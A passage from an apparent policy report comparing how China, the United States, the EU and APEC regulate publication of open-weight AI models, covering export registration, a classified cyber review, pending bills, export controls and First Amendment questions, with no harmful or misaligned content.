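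These provisions come closest to a test of danger. How much they affect open models depends on whether a general-purpose model that can write malware counts as malicious-code technology. If it does, the ban strictly limits capability, and Chinese companies would have trouble publishing any model as skilled at hacking as GLM-5.3. If the ban covers only specialised tools, a company could publish such a model as long as it didn't sell it as a hacking tool.

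The narrower reading fits better with the rest of the policy. The ministry promised automatic licensing for open-source AI when Chinese open models were already good at hacking, and said the great majority of AI technologies could still be exported freely. Vulnerability discovery is restricted rather than banned, so a model that is very good at finding flaws could still qualify for an automatic licence.

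Nothing comparable applies to biology. The catalogue would prohibit exports of certain pathogen technologies, but the three criteria for large models don't cover whether a model could help someone use those technologies. Huang's proposal had explicitly covered this danger.

### The first registrations

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already completed the process. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account as saying that they had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately replied to requests for comment. The same account had explained tiered control to a general audience in July, so it is a good guide to official thinking but not an independent source.

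The report suggests that officials treat open publication as something to register. The announcement doesn't mention open publication by name, although an open licence authorises people abroad to use the technology. DeepSeek's existing open models were already outside the controls, so its registration presumably concerned either private licences or a model it had not yet published.

The phrase about obtaining rights is harder to interpret. The announcement describes a register and doesn't mention approval. If the ministry can refuse to complete a registration, the duty already works like a licence. Otherwise, a company obtains its rights by filling in the form.

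In either case, the process hasn't stopped the leading developers from publishing weights. Around 4 November, nearly three weeks after the duty took effect, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. If Beijing had wanted to use the new rules against open models with strong hacking skills, this release would have been an obvious opportunity.

### Danger or ownership

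The ministry says it wants to prevent the loss of control over technology and its improper spread, but the details of the draft mostly serve to keep valuable technology in Chinese hands.

Under the draft, a company needs a licence to install a new model on a foreign bank's servers, where one identified customer gets the weights. If it posts the same weights online, the licence is automatic, even though anyone, including criminals, can download them. A rule aimed at misuse would treat open release more strictly. The draft makes more sense as industrial policy, since a private deal could give a foreign company exclusive use of Chinese technology, while an open release spreads Chinese models and leaves the developer free to use its own work.

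The exemption for public technology could even encourage companies to publish their models' weights. Rong notes that ERNIE 5.0 doesn't benefit from the exemption because it is closed. If Baidu published the weights, it could install the model anywhere in the world without a licence for that technology.

Rong traces the policy to Manus, a start-up that developed a popular AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy the company for $2–2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus said in August that the deal was off. Testing whether the agent was dangerous could not have prevented such a sale, but the registration duty, which covers transfers of ownership and changes of control, would give officials early notice of a similar one.

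The spokesperson also said the ministry would promptly remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced. This makes sense if the aim is to protect a commercial lead, but not if it is to prevent misuse, because a model that can help someone make a virus doesn't become safer when a better model appears. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) likewise justified the update as a way of "preventing the outflow of core technologies".

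The ministry's concern about misuse is probably sincere, at least in cybersecurity, because attackers could use an open Chinese model against Chinese systems. But an export catalogue is a poor way to prevent that, because it controls transfers out of the country, and criminals inside China can download the same weights.

### Other rules that might apply

China checks some AI products before they reach the public. Its 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require providers of services that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures govern services offered to people in China, so they would apply to a Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on open weights, but not to a developer that only posts the weights online.

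The AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, comes from a national standards committee and is separate from the similarly named Shanghai AI Lab framework. The first two versions were guidance, with no penalties for developers that ignored them. If version 3.0 is also guidance, it would not bind anyone until a law or mandatory standard adopted its terms, though Chinese standards often develop from such guidance.

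The most detailed Chinese guidance on open weights is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai and Concordia AI wrote as a companion to the Shanghai AI Lab framework. The companion calls for worst-case fine-tuning tests and for suspending releases in the red zone. Both frameworks are voluntary, and China's compulsory procedure does not assess how dangerous a model is.

### Whether the rules are acceptable

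Judged by the four questions about acceptability, the registration duty does very well, which helps explain why Beijing adopted it.

The draft list spares most releases. It excludes small models that don't use sensitive data, and open releases of the largest models would get automatic licences. More models will exceed 2 trillion parameters as developers build bigger ones, but the ministry can raise that threshold when it updates the catalogue.

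The duty applies only to technology leaving China, so DeepSeek has to register and an American competitor doesn't. Beijing accepted these unequal terms without asking any other country to impose the same duty. That suggests a promoting government will put a condition on its own companies alone if the burden is light enough. It is much weaker evidence that such a government would accept conditions that could delay or block a release.

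The Commerce Ministry runs the register itself and doesn't ask for weights or test questions, so no rival gets access to anything. Beijing also kept some influence over who benefits by promising to further ease exports that support joint work among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

Registration also seems to be quick. DeepSeek and MiniMax finished within six days, though the announcement sets no deadline for processing registrations. A company's duty ends once it has registered, so it doesn't have to monitor copies of the weights.

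These advantages exist largely because the duty requires so little. Registration can take six days because nobody runs any tests. If Beijing asked for a thorough fine-tuning test, it would have to accept a delay of several weeks or begin the test before the developer finished the model.

Still, the register legally requires companies to tell officials about a planned release before the weights are public. Beijing had no such requirement in July, when Moonshot published Kimi K3. The ministry could add a question about dangerous-capability tests to the form without creating a new agency or licence. It would need outside help to judge the answers, since its staff specialise in trade. Chinese institutes that already evaluate models, such as Shanghai AI Lab, could do that work.

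The final catalogue will make it clearer whether Beijing intends to go that way. The clearest sign would be an exception to automatic licensing for models above some level of hacking or biological skill. Defining malicious-code technology to include general-purpose models would have a similar effect, though probably a much larger one than the ministry intends. If the final text keeps automatic licensing for every open release and still measures models by size and rank, companies will have to tell the state what they are publishing without having to find out first whether it is safe.

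## What the United States, the European Union and APEC have accepted

China makes developers register some open releases before they publish the weights. The US government asks less of developers, while the European Union asks much more of those who make the largest models.

### The 2024 decision to monitor

In 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department whether the government should restrict models whose weights are widely available. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, concluded in July 2024 that there was too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended monitoring open models and keeping the option to restrict some of them later.

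Officials would choose an early indicator for each danger, including unlikely ones, along with a threshold and possible responses if the indicator crossed it. The responses ranged from requiring hosting platforms to remove certain weights to barring all public access to a model. NTIA also wanted the government to set criteria for which models needed testing before their weights were released, and to publish the results as far as possible. It warned against using model size as the only criterion, since Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat the older Llama 2 with 70 billion on several benchmarks.

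NTIA's most useful idea was the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open model matching it. Restrictions work best before any open model has the capability, so a short runway leaves little time to act. AISI estimated in 2026 that this gap was four to seven months for hacking, which would rarely be long enough to pass a law. A government would need to set its threshold and prepare its response before a closed model reached the dangerous level.

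President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan encourages open models. His administration still monitors capabilities without restricting weights, as NTIA advised, but it has published no thresholds.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its review of new models covers only hacking. The order directs several agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer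 and the government choose together.

This amounts to voluntary staged release. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer. To help defenders use the time, the order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and it directs the federal cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

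Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or publishing AI models. Agencies therefore can't use the order to build a licensing system, but Congress could still create one.

Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. Liu would bring in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for funding. An outside check would matter even more for open models, because a mistaken clearance can't be undone.

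### Why the framework left out open models

The White House showed AI companies the resulting framework on 4 August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither phrase clearly. It states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the final product.

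Taking part is voluntary, although Xinhua reported that some industry representatives thought it would be risky to release a covered model without the review.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defended the exemption in *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argues that people turn an open model into thousands of variants, so a federal test could be out of date within days and still give users false confidence. He also thinks mandatory testing would favour large companies, which can absorb months of compliance costs, and that China would gain from anything that slowed American open releases.

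The point about variants is a good objection to testing only the version the developer ships. It is much weaker against a worst-case test like OpenAI's, in which the testers make the dangerous variant themselves. The argument about costs, like David Sacks's, is a weak objection to a 30-day review of a few state-of-the-art models.

Oktenli instead proposes that developers publish evaluations others can repeat, and that high-risk systems be tested where they run, with their actual tools and permissions. This testing could catch a hospital's badly configured AI agent, but it would miss criminals' agents because criminals have no reason to submit them.

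Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned that the distinction between open and closed models could become hard to defend as open models approached the frontier in hacking. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched a closed model from June in AISI's tests. But Kimi is Chinese, and the review relies on American companies to cooperate. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy said the review "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

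The exemption has probably made little difference for American models so far. Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind the best closed models in early December, so a review of state-of-the-art models might well not have covered it anyway. The exemption will matter once an American company is about to publish weights as capable as the best closed models, which is also when a review would be most useful.

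### Where the exemption stands in December 2026

Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that at the same meeting where officials presented the exemption, they told companies they were considering extending the review to open models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

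No public announcement has confirmed that change. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September, and in October Liu noted that the order gives no public definition of a covered model. The exemption is therefore the last known policy. A plan to narrow it has been reported, but outsiders can't check whether the text has changed.

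Because the framework is secret, a start-up that wants to publish weights can't tell how close its model is to the threshold. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. A secret framework also can't serve as a template for a matching Chinese rule.

### What Congress might require

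The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its six sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee.

The bill's definition of deployment is broad enough to include publishing weights. If a company first sells access to a model and later publishes the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, the publication could count as a "substantial modification" that requires an assessment of catastrophic risk, even if the model was safe enough to offer as a service.

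The bill would affect very few developers. It defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The main duties apply only to companies that, over three years, have more than $50 million in revenue and spend at least $1 billion on AI. They would have to publish a risk framework, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year. In the framework, each company would explain its thresholds and how it decides whether to deploy a model. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also face assessments by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses.

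Each company would still choose its own thresholds, subject to minimum requirements that the department would write. For most developers, the bill would make ceilings like Meta's legally binding without specifying how high they should be.

The bill also addresses marginal risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model can create such a risk by helping someone develop a weapon, but only if that help "is not publicly available". The model's answers don't count if people can find much the same information elsewhere, unless the other source is itself a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A company therefore couldn't easily excuse a release by pointing to information already available from Kimi or GLM. This would limit the upward drift of relative ceilings, though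 a lawyer could still argue that help from a downloadable model is publicly available.

A Senate bill that Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 is tougher on developers. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, anyone deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over weights, code and training data on request. Publishing an open-source model would count as deployment, and fines would start at $1 million a day. The summary mentions no pass mark for the tests.

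In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block models it judged unsafe, with a right of appeal to a federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays Reuters' account that the negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government should have. They had published no text, so it is unclear whether the bill would cover open weights. If it did, it would also need a notice or waiting period, because a blocking order issued the day after publication would achieve little.

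Other bills go in the opposite direction. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on one that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. According to AlgeriaTech's *The Bill That Tests Washington’s AI Patience*, H.R. 8094, a House disclosure bill, would exempt fully open-source models because their developers already publish so much. But nobody can learn how dangerous a model is from its published weights without testing it.

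### What the EU asks of open models

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has given developers of general-purpose models four basic duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of open models are exempt from documenting the model for regulators and other companies if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use. They still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data, because the weights reveal little about that data.

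Many open-weight models may not qualify. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that limit use by the number of users or require a separate commercial licence for certain uses. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, which requires large hosting businesses to negotiate separate agreements, would probably be excluded.

The exemption ends when a model has what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning its capabilities are so advanced that it could do serious harm across the EU. The exemption exists because open developers already publish much of the information that regulators want. Publishing that information doesn't make a model less able to help with a cyberattack, so the Act doesn't exempt models with systemic risk for being open.

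The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that a model will pass it. According to the Act's recitals, this early notice is especially important for planned open releases, because problems are harder to fix after release. A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is safe, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as their capabilities or number of users.

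| Model | Training compute | Above the EU line of 10²⁵? | Above the line of 10²⁶ in the US bills? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | About 7.6 × 10²⁴ at most | No | No |
| Invented model using 50 billion of its 2 trillion parameters at a time, 30 trillion text fragments | 9 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Invented model using all of its 500 billion parameters, 40 trillion text fragments | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

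The EU compute threshold is one-tenth of the American one, but it would still miss the model that OpenAI thought might reach its High level in biology after fine-tuning. Efficient designs that use only part of the model at a time make it more likely that capable models will fall below the threshold, and many of the leading Chinese open models use them. The power to designate individual models is therefore an important part of the EU law for open weights.

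The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The developer must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. None of these duties requires the developer to get the Commission's permission before release.

### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the law, and others must show compliance another way. The code's safety and security chapter covers biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

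The Code's most important sentence for open weights says that safeguards should be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. This is close to a tamper-resistance condition, but it sets no attack budget or pass mark. Under the Code, testers should also be as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might realistically misuse it. For published weights, that should mean fine-tuning the model before testing it.

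Signatories promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they set themselves. They give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the market. The AI Office may let a company that acts in good faith send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 working days later. This concession is sensible for a closed service, but an open model could spread around the world before the AI Office reads the full report.

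Some of the Code's duties suit open models better. The obligation to protect weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them. The Code suggests that companies look for incidents in police and media reports, research papers and online forums, and make it easy for users to report problems. A developer can do all of this without tracking copies of the model. Deadlines for a first report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

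By August 2025, 26 companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Several of them publish open models. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. None of the big Chinese developers had signed. So the Code began without the companies whose open models now lead the field, although the Act applies to them if they offer their models in the EU.

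### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 (Enterprise DNA, 2026). It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The Commission can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is a strong power over a closed service. Once weights are published, the Commission could get the original files taken down and might persuade hosting companies to stop offering the model, but it could not remove private copies. It would need to use its influence before the release, and the two-week notice is the best opportunity the law provides.

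The Commission's enforcement powers are only four months old. The hardest case will be a developer with no staff or assets in Europe. Developers outside the EU must appoint a representative there for any model with systemic risk, including open ones. If a company in Beijing ignored that duty, the Commission could fine it but might struggle to collect. European businesses would then have to decide whether to build on a model whose developer had broken the law.

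### The Chengdu Statement

The United States and China have both endorsed one recent text on open-source AI, from APEC (2026), the Asia-Pacific forum of 21 economies. APEC's digital ministers met in Chengdu, China, on 23 July, the same day Britain and the United States published their assessment of Kimi K3.

The ministers noted the important role of "trusted open-source approaches" and encouraged governments to back open-source work whose developers provide "strong security assurance" while building and deploying it. An APEC forum on AI repeated the wording the next day.

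This commits no government to anything. The ministers only "encourage" support and acknowledge elsewhere in the statement that their economies take different approaches, and there is no deadline, test or reporting requirement. A government could let a company publish an untested model without breaking the agreement.

The phrase "security assurance" is also ambiguous. In software it usually means evidence that a program has no exploitable flaws or hidden backdoors. A model could meet that standard and still help someone plan a biological attack. The United States might have been thinking of backdoors in Chinese models, and China of protecting its own systems from hackers. Neither reading requires evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities.

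Still, the wording links government support to security work during development, before release. An American or Chinese official who proposed testing open models could present the tests as carrying out a statement that both governments had already endorsed. That would help somewhat in a negotiation, though it leaves all the difficult details unresolved.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

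Open weights seem to have come closest to the US and Chinese presidents' agenda in the spring. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) cites American media reports that the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups was one of three AI topics scheduled for their Beijing summit, though neither government had officially confirmed this. The article calls the governance of open-weight models "underexplored and unusually promising" as a subject for cooperation.

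The autumn talks appear to have produced nothing specific on open weights, which none of the reported outcomes mentions. After a September summit, Axios reported that the United States and China would hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. In November the presidents met again in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China stressed human control in its account.

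The incident channel might help after a release has gone wrong. If criminals used a Chinese open model against American hospitals, US officials could at least ask Beijing what the developer knew about it. To prevent such an attack, the two sides would have to discuss models before their weights were public.

### The four questions

Özcan and colleagues compared the rules in the EU, the United States, China and Britain and found no common standard for when a developer should release an advanced model openly. The four questions about acceptability help explain why these governments set such different conditions.

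| Condition | Spares most releases? | Equal terms for foreign developers? | No access for a rival state? | Quick and finite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US review with the exemption | Yes, all open ones | Yes for open models, which are all exempt | Yes | Yes, no duty |
| US review without the exemption | Yes | No, Chinese developers stay outside | Yes | Up to 30 days, then trusted partners |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Possibly, inside the US | Yes for American developers | No, yearly audits |
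| EU duties for systemic risk | Yes, though more models cross the line as training grows | Yes, inside the EU | Not for foreign developers | No, incident reports continue |
| Chengdu Statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, no duty |

The EU accepted duties that do badly on two of the questions. One reason may be that Europe uses far more leading models than it makes, so most of the cost falls on companies elsewhere. The main danger for Europe is that developers will exclude it. Meta's 2025 licence for Llama 4 denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use the model, though criminals there could still download it.

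The continuing duties are less of an obstacle than the table suggests, because a developer can meet them without controlling downloaded copies. An annual audit examines the company, and the Code's incident duty relies on public reports and what users tell the developer.

The hardest question for Washington is whether foreign developers would face equal terms. If the review had covered Ergo, started only once the model was ready and taken 30 days, Ergo would have trailed the closed frontier by 207 days instead of 177, while Moonshot would not have had to wait. The administration could reduce that delay by starting the review before training finished, since the order already lets developers consult the government about models under development. Only Beijing could remove the remaining disadvantage, by making its own developers wait too.

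## What a full restriction would add

A full restriction would bar developers from publishing the weights of a whole class of models, whatever their test results. The class would therefore have to be defined by something other than a dangerous-capability test, such as training compute, number of parameters or country of origin. China, the United States and the European Union have no such rule for capable models in general, but Washington and Beijing have both considered stricter rules than they now have. In July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry discussed with developers options as strict as a ban on public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

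### Whom each kind of restriction reaches

The simplest full restriction is a ban on publishing model weights. It works on companies with staff, offices and customers in the country, and the few firms that can train a leading model all have those. Officials would also notice violations quickly, since anyone can see what is online. But a developer could move the work to a subsidiary in a more permissive country. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* set out this option in 2024 and included a warning that restrictions could drive investment and talent abroad. Leaks are another weakness. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers.

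An export licence requirement would end open release in practice, although it seems milder because it leaves domestic publication alone. Licensing works when a company sends weights to a named customer abroad, but a public website can't reliably tell who is downloading a file, and anyone in the country can send a copy overseas. To comply, a developer would have to check every recipient's identity, so the weights would no longer be openly available. An article in Just Security makes this objection and predicts that partial limits would be "porous and ineffective" anyway.

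A ban on foreign models would apply to users instead of developers. In July, American officials threatened Chinese AI companies with the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies may not supply without a licence. Listing Moonshot would limit what Americans could sell to it, but wouldn't by itself stop them from downloading its model Kimi. A ban would have to forbid hosting or using the model. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Washington had done neither by mid-October, and that the American response consisted mainly of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for domestic competitors.

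Such measures change what banks and government agencies run, but criminals can still download Kimi from a foreign site. A law-abiding company might also use Kimi without knowing, since anyone can fine-tune a model and publish it under a new name.

Governments could also require hosting sites such as Hugging Face to remove listed weights and any modified copies they recognised, and require cloud companies to refuse to run them. This would reach the many users who don't own specialised chips, whichever country their model came from, but not file-sharing networks or private machines. A company that rents out bare chips may not know which model a customer is running, and if it had to find out, hospitals and banks with confidential data would have good reason to leave. These requirements work best against models that need a rack of expensive hardware. They would do little about Muse Spark Open,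 which can run on two desktop computers.

### What American export controls have tried

The US government has twice used export controls on AI models, and both times it left published weights alone.

The first was the Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, expanded its controls on chips and added one on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that no existing model was powerful enough to fall under the new control, and that the threshold would rise automatically as open models improved. There is little point in restricting a closed model that is no better than one anybody can download. But the rising threshold also meant that any company publishing a stronger open model would loosen the controls on everyone's closed models.

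The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials objected that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. None of these objections was specifically about weights, and no company ever had to comply, so the rule provides almost no evidence of how well controls on weights work.

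In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. The department lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. Michael Aaron Cody argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere.

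Competitors quickly took advantage. According to Lawfare, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and even the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open weights to "control their fate". Still, the order took the models offline, and the government could lift it once it had the safeguards it wanted. If Anthropic had already published the weights, the order would have affected only the company's own service.

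Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious one is just before release, when the developer still controls every copy. Another is the computing power for training. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under an American rule that took effect on 19 November, data centres with advanced chips need a licence to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule could slow the next Kimi whatever Beijing decides about publication. It can't affect the copies of Kimi already in circulation, and it would slow harmless Chinese models as much as dangerous ones.

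People also evade controls on computing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes a grey market in chips that is growing faster than regulators can contain it, and predicts that people will get round any single point of control. It recommends combining several controls, including limits on access to models that companies run.

### Whether weights are speech

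An American restriction would also have to survive in court. The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to block publication in advance, and several organisations told NTIA that this protection covers model weights. The Abundance Institute compared weights to object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, because both communicate information to a computer. Mozilla pointed out that courts have repeatedly treated source code as expressive.

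The precedent most often cited is *Bernstein v. United States*, in which a mathematician challenged the government's demand that he get a licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999. The court then withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision, so the case is a weaker precedent than the 1999 ruling suggests.

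The analogy with source code also has a weakness, because programmers can read source code and learn from it, but nobody can find an idea by reading a trillion weights. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, whom NTIA cites for the other side, says there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out the classic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor must decide quickly, go to court itself to uphold a refusal, and bear the burden of proof there. The court must then rule promptly. For open weights, that might mean an agency would have 30 days to test a model, then have to let the developer publish it or persuade a judge that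 publication was dangerous.

Conditions are easier to reconcile with these protections than a full restriction is. An agency that refuses to license one model can show a judge the test results. If it bars every model above a compute threshold, it has to justify keeping harmless models private as well, and it may have no test results for any of them. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines possible challenges under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law, and concludes that lawmakers can regulate effectively if they draft the rules carefully.

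The June order was drafted less carefully. The Commerce Department imposed it by secret letter and without warning. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is unclear whether a company "exports" anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. A download from abroad looks much more like an export, since the recipient gets the file. But American export rules have long exempted most published software, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law to control open weights.

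### Who would bear the cost

Defenders would lose tools that some of them already depend on. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at the company. The model worked through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days, and the company kept its sensitive data on its own hardware. An American ban on foreign models would have made that investigation illegal without stopping the attackers from using the same model. A ban on American companies publishing model weights would have made no difference, because GLM is Chinese.

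A full restriction would prevent some kinds of research. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) lists fine-tuning, examining a model's internal workings, combining models and developing ways to run them more efficiently, none of which is possible through an ordinary API. Governments could arrange access to unpublished weights for vetted researchers. That would help established institutes, but students and small laboratories would have more trouble passing the vetting.

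Countries with the fewest alternatives may lose the most from a full restriction. African developers pick a model on practical grounds, which Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, lists as "affordability, access, and agency". China's October draft was mild towards open releases but still worried some observers. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published that month, Vivek Chilukuri treats the draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long support for open weights, and considers what that would mean for other countries' AI sovereignty.

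Under a restriction, these countries would keep the models they have already downloaded but get no more updates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. If no better open model appeared and closed models kept improving, a ministry that had built its services on Kimi would be 458 days behind a year later. It could then catch up only by renting a closed model on a foreign company's terms. Running the old model could also become harder, because the American rule of 19 November added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

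A full restriction would also harm the country that imposed it. Brookings warns that American rules penalising open weights would give other countries the lead in open models. Mishcon de Reya (2026), a British law firm, says restricting access may favour large AI companies while failing to stop sophisticated attackers.

### Acting alone, acting together, and conditions

A ban has no end date, so it protects people until someone else publishes comparable weights. How long that takes depends on who else restricts releases. If a country acts alone, the protection lasts at most as long as its lead in open models.

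Suppose developers in country A always publish the first model with a new dangerous capability. Developers in country B publish a comparable one three months later, and the best developers in the rest of the world follow a year after A. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that nobody leaks anything.

| Policy | Delay before anyone can download the capability | What happens to harmless models in the same class |
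|---|---|---|
| A restricts alone | 3 months | A's stay private |
| B restricts alone | None | B's stay private |
| A and B both restrict | 12 months | Both countries' stay private |
| A and B impose conditions, and the tests catch every dangerous model | 12 months | Developers publish them after testing |
| A and B impose conditions, and the tests miss A's first dangerous model | None | Developers publish them after testing |

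In December 2026, China is country A. China's best open model was 84 days ahead of the best American one by Raschka's measure of general ability. An American ban on publishing would therefore keep almost nothing from attackers, unless an American open model happened to be ahead in some particular skill. A Chinese ban would delay attackers' access to each new level of capability by about 12 weeks if American open models kept improving at the same pace. But Beijing would give up much of the influence abroad that it hopes to gain from open models, and users of Chinese models would probably switch to American ones.

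A joint ban would achieve far more. The delay might even exceed 12 months, because many developers elsewhere build on Chinese or American open models and would have to do without new ones. But a country that kept publishing would attract users worldwide, and perhaps some of the researchers and investors that NTIA worried about losing.

Several observers expected in 2026 that both governments would become stricter. Uren suspected in July that the "golden age" of highly capable open models was ending. The same month, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that the Chinese proposals included simple licensing for less capable models and much tighter control and monitoring of the best ones. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, wrote on 1 October that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Two weeks later, the Chinese draft provided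 for automatic licensing of open releases. Fedasiuk may still prove right, but a joint ban doesn't look close.

If the tests catch every dangerous model, joint conditions hold those models back for as long as a joint ban would, and still let everyone have the others. If only one country imposes conditions, the delay is again no longer than that country's lead.

### When the tests are wrong

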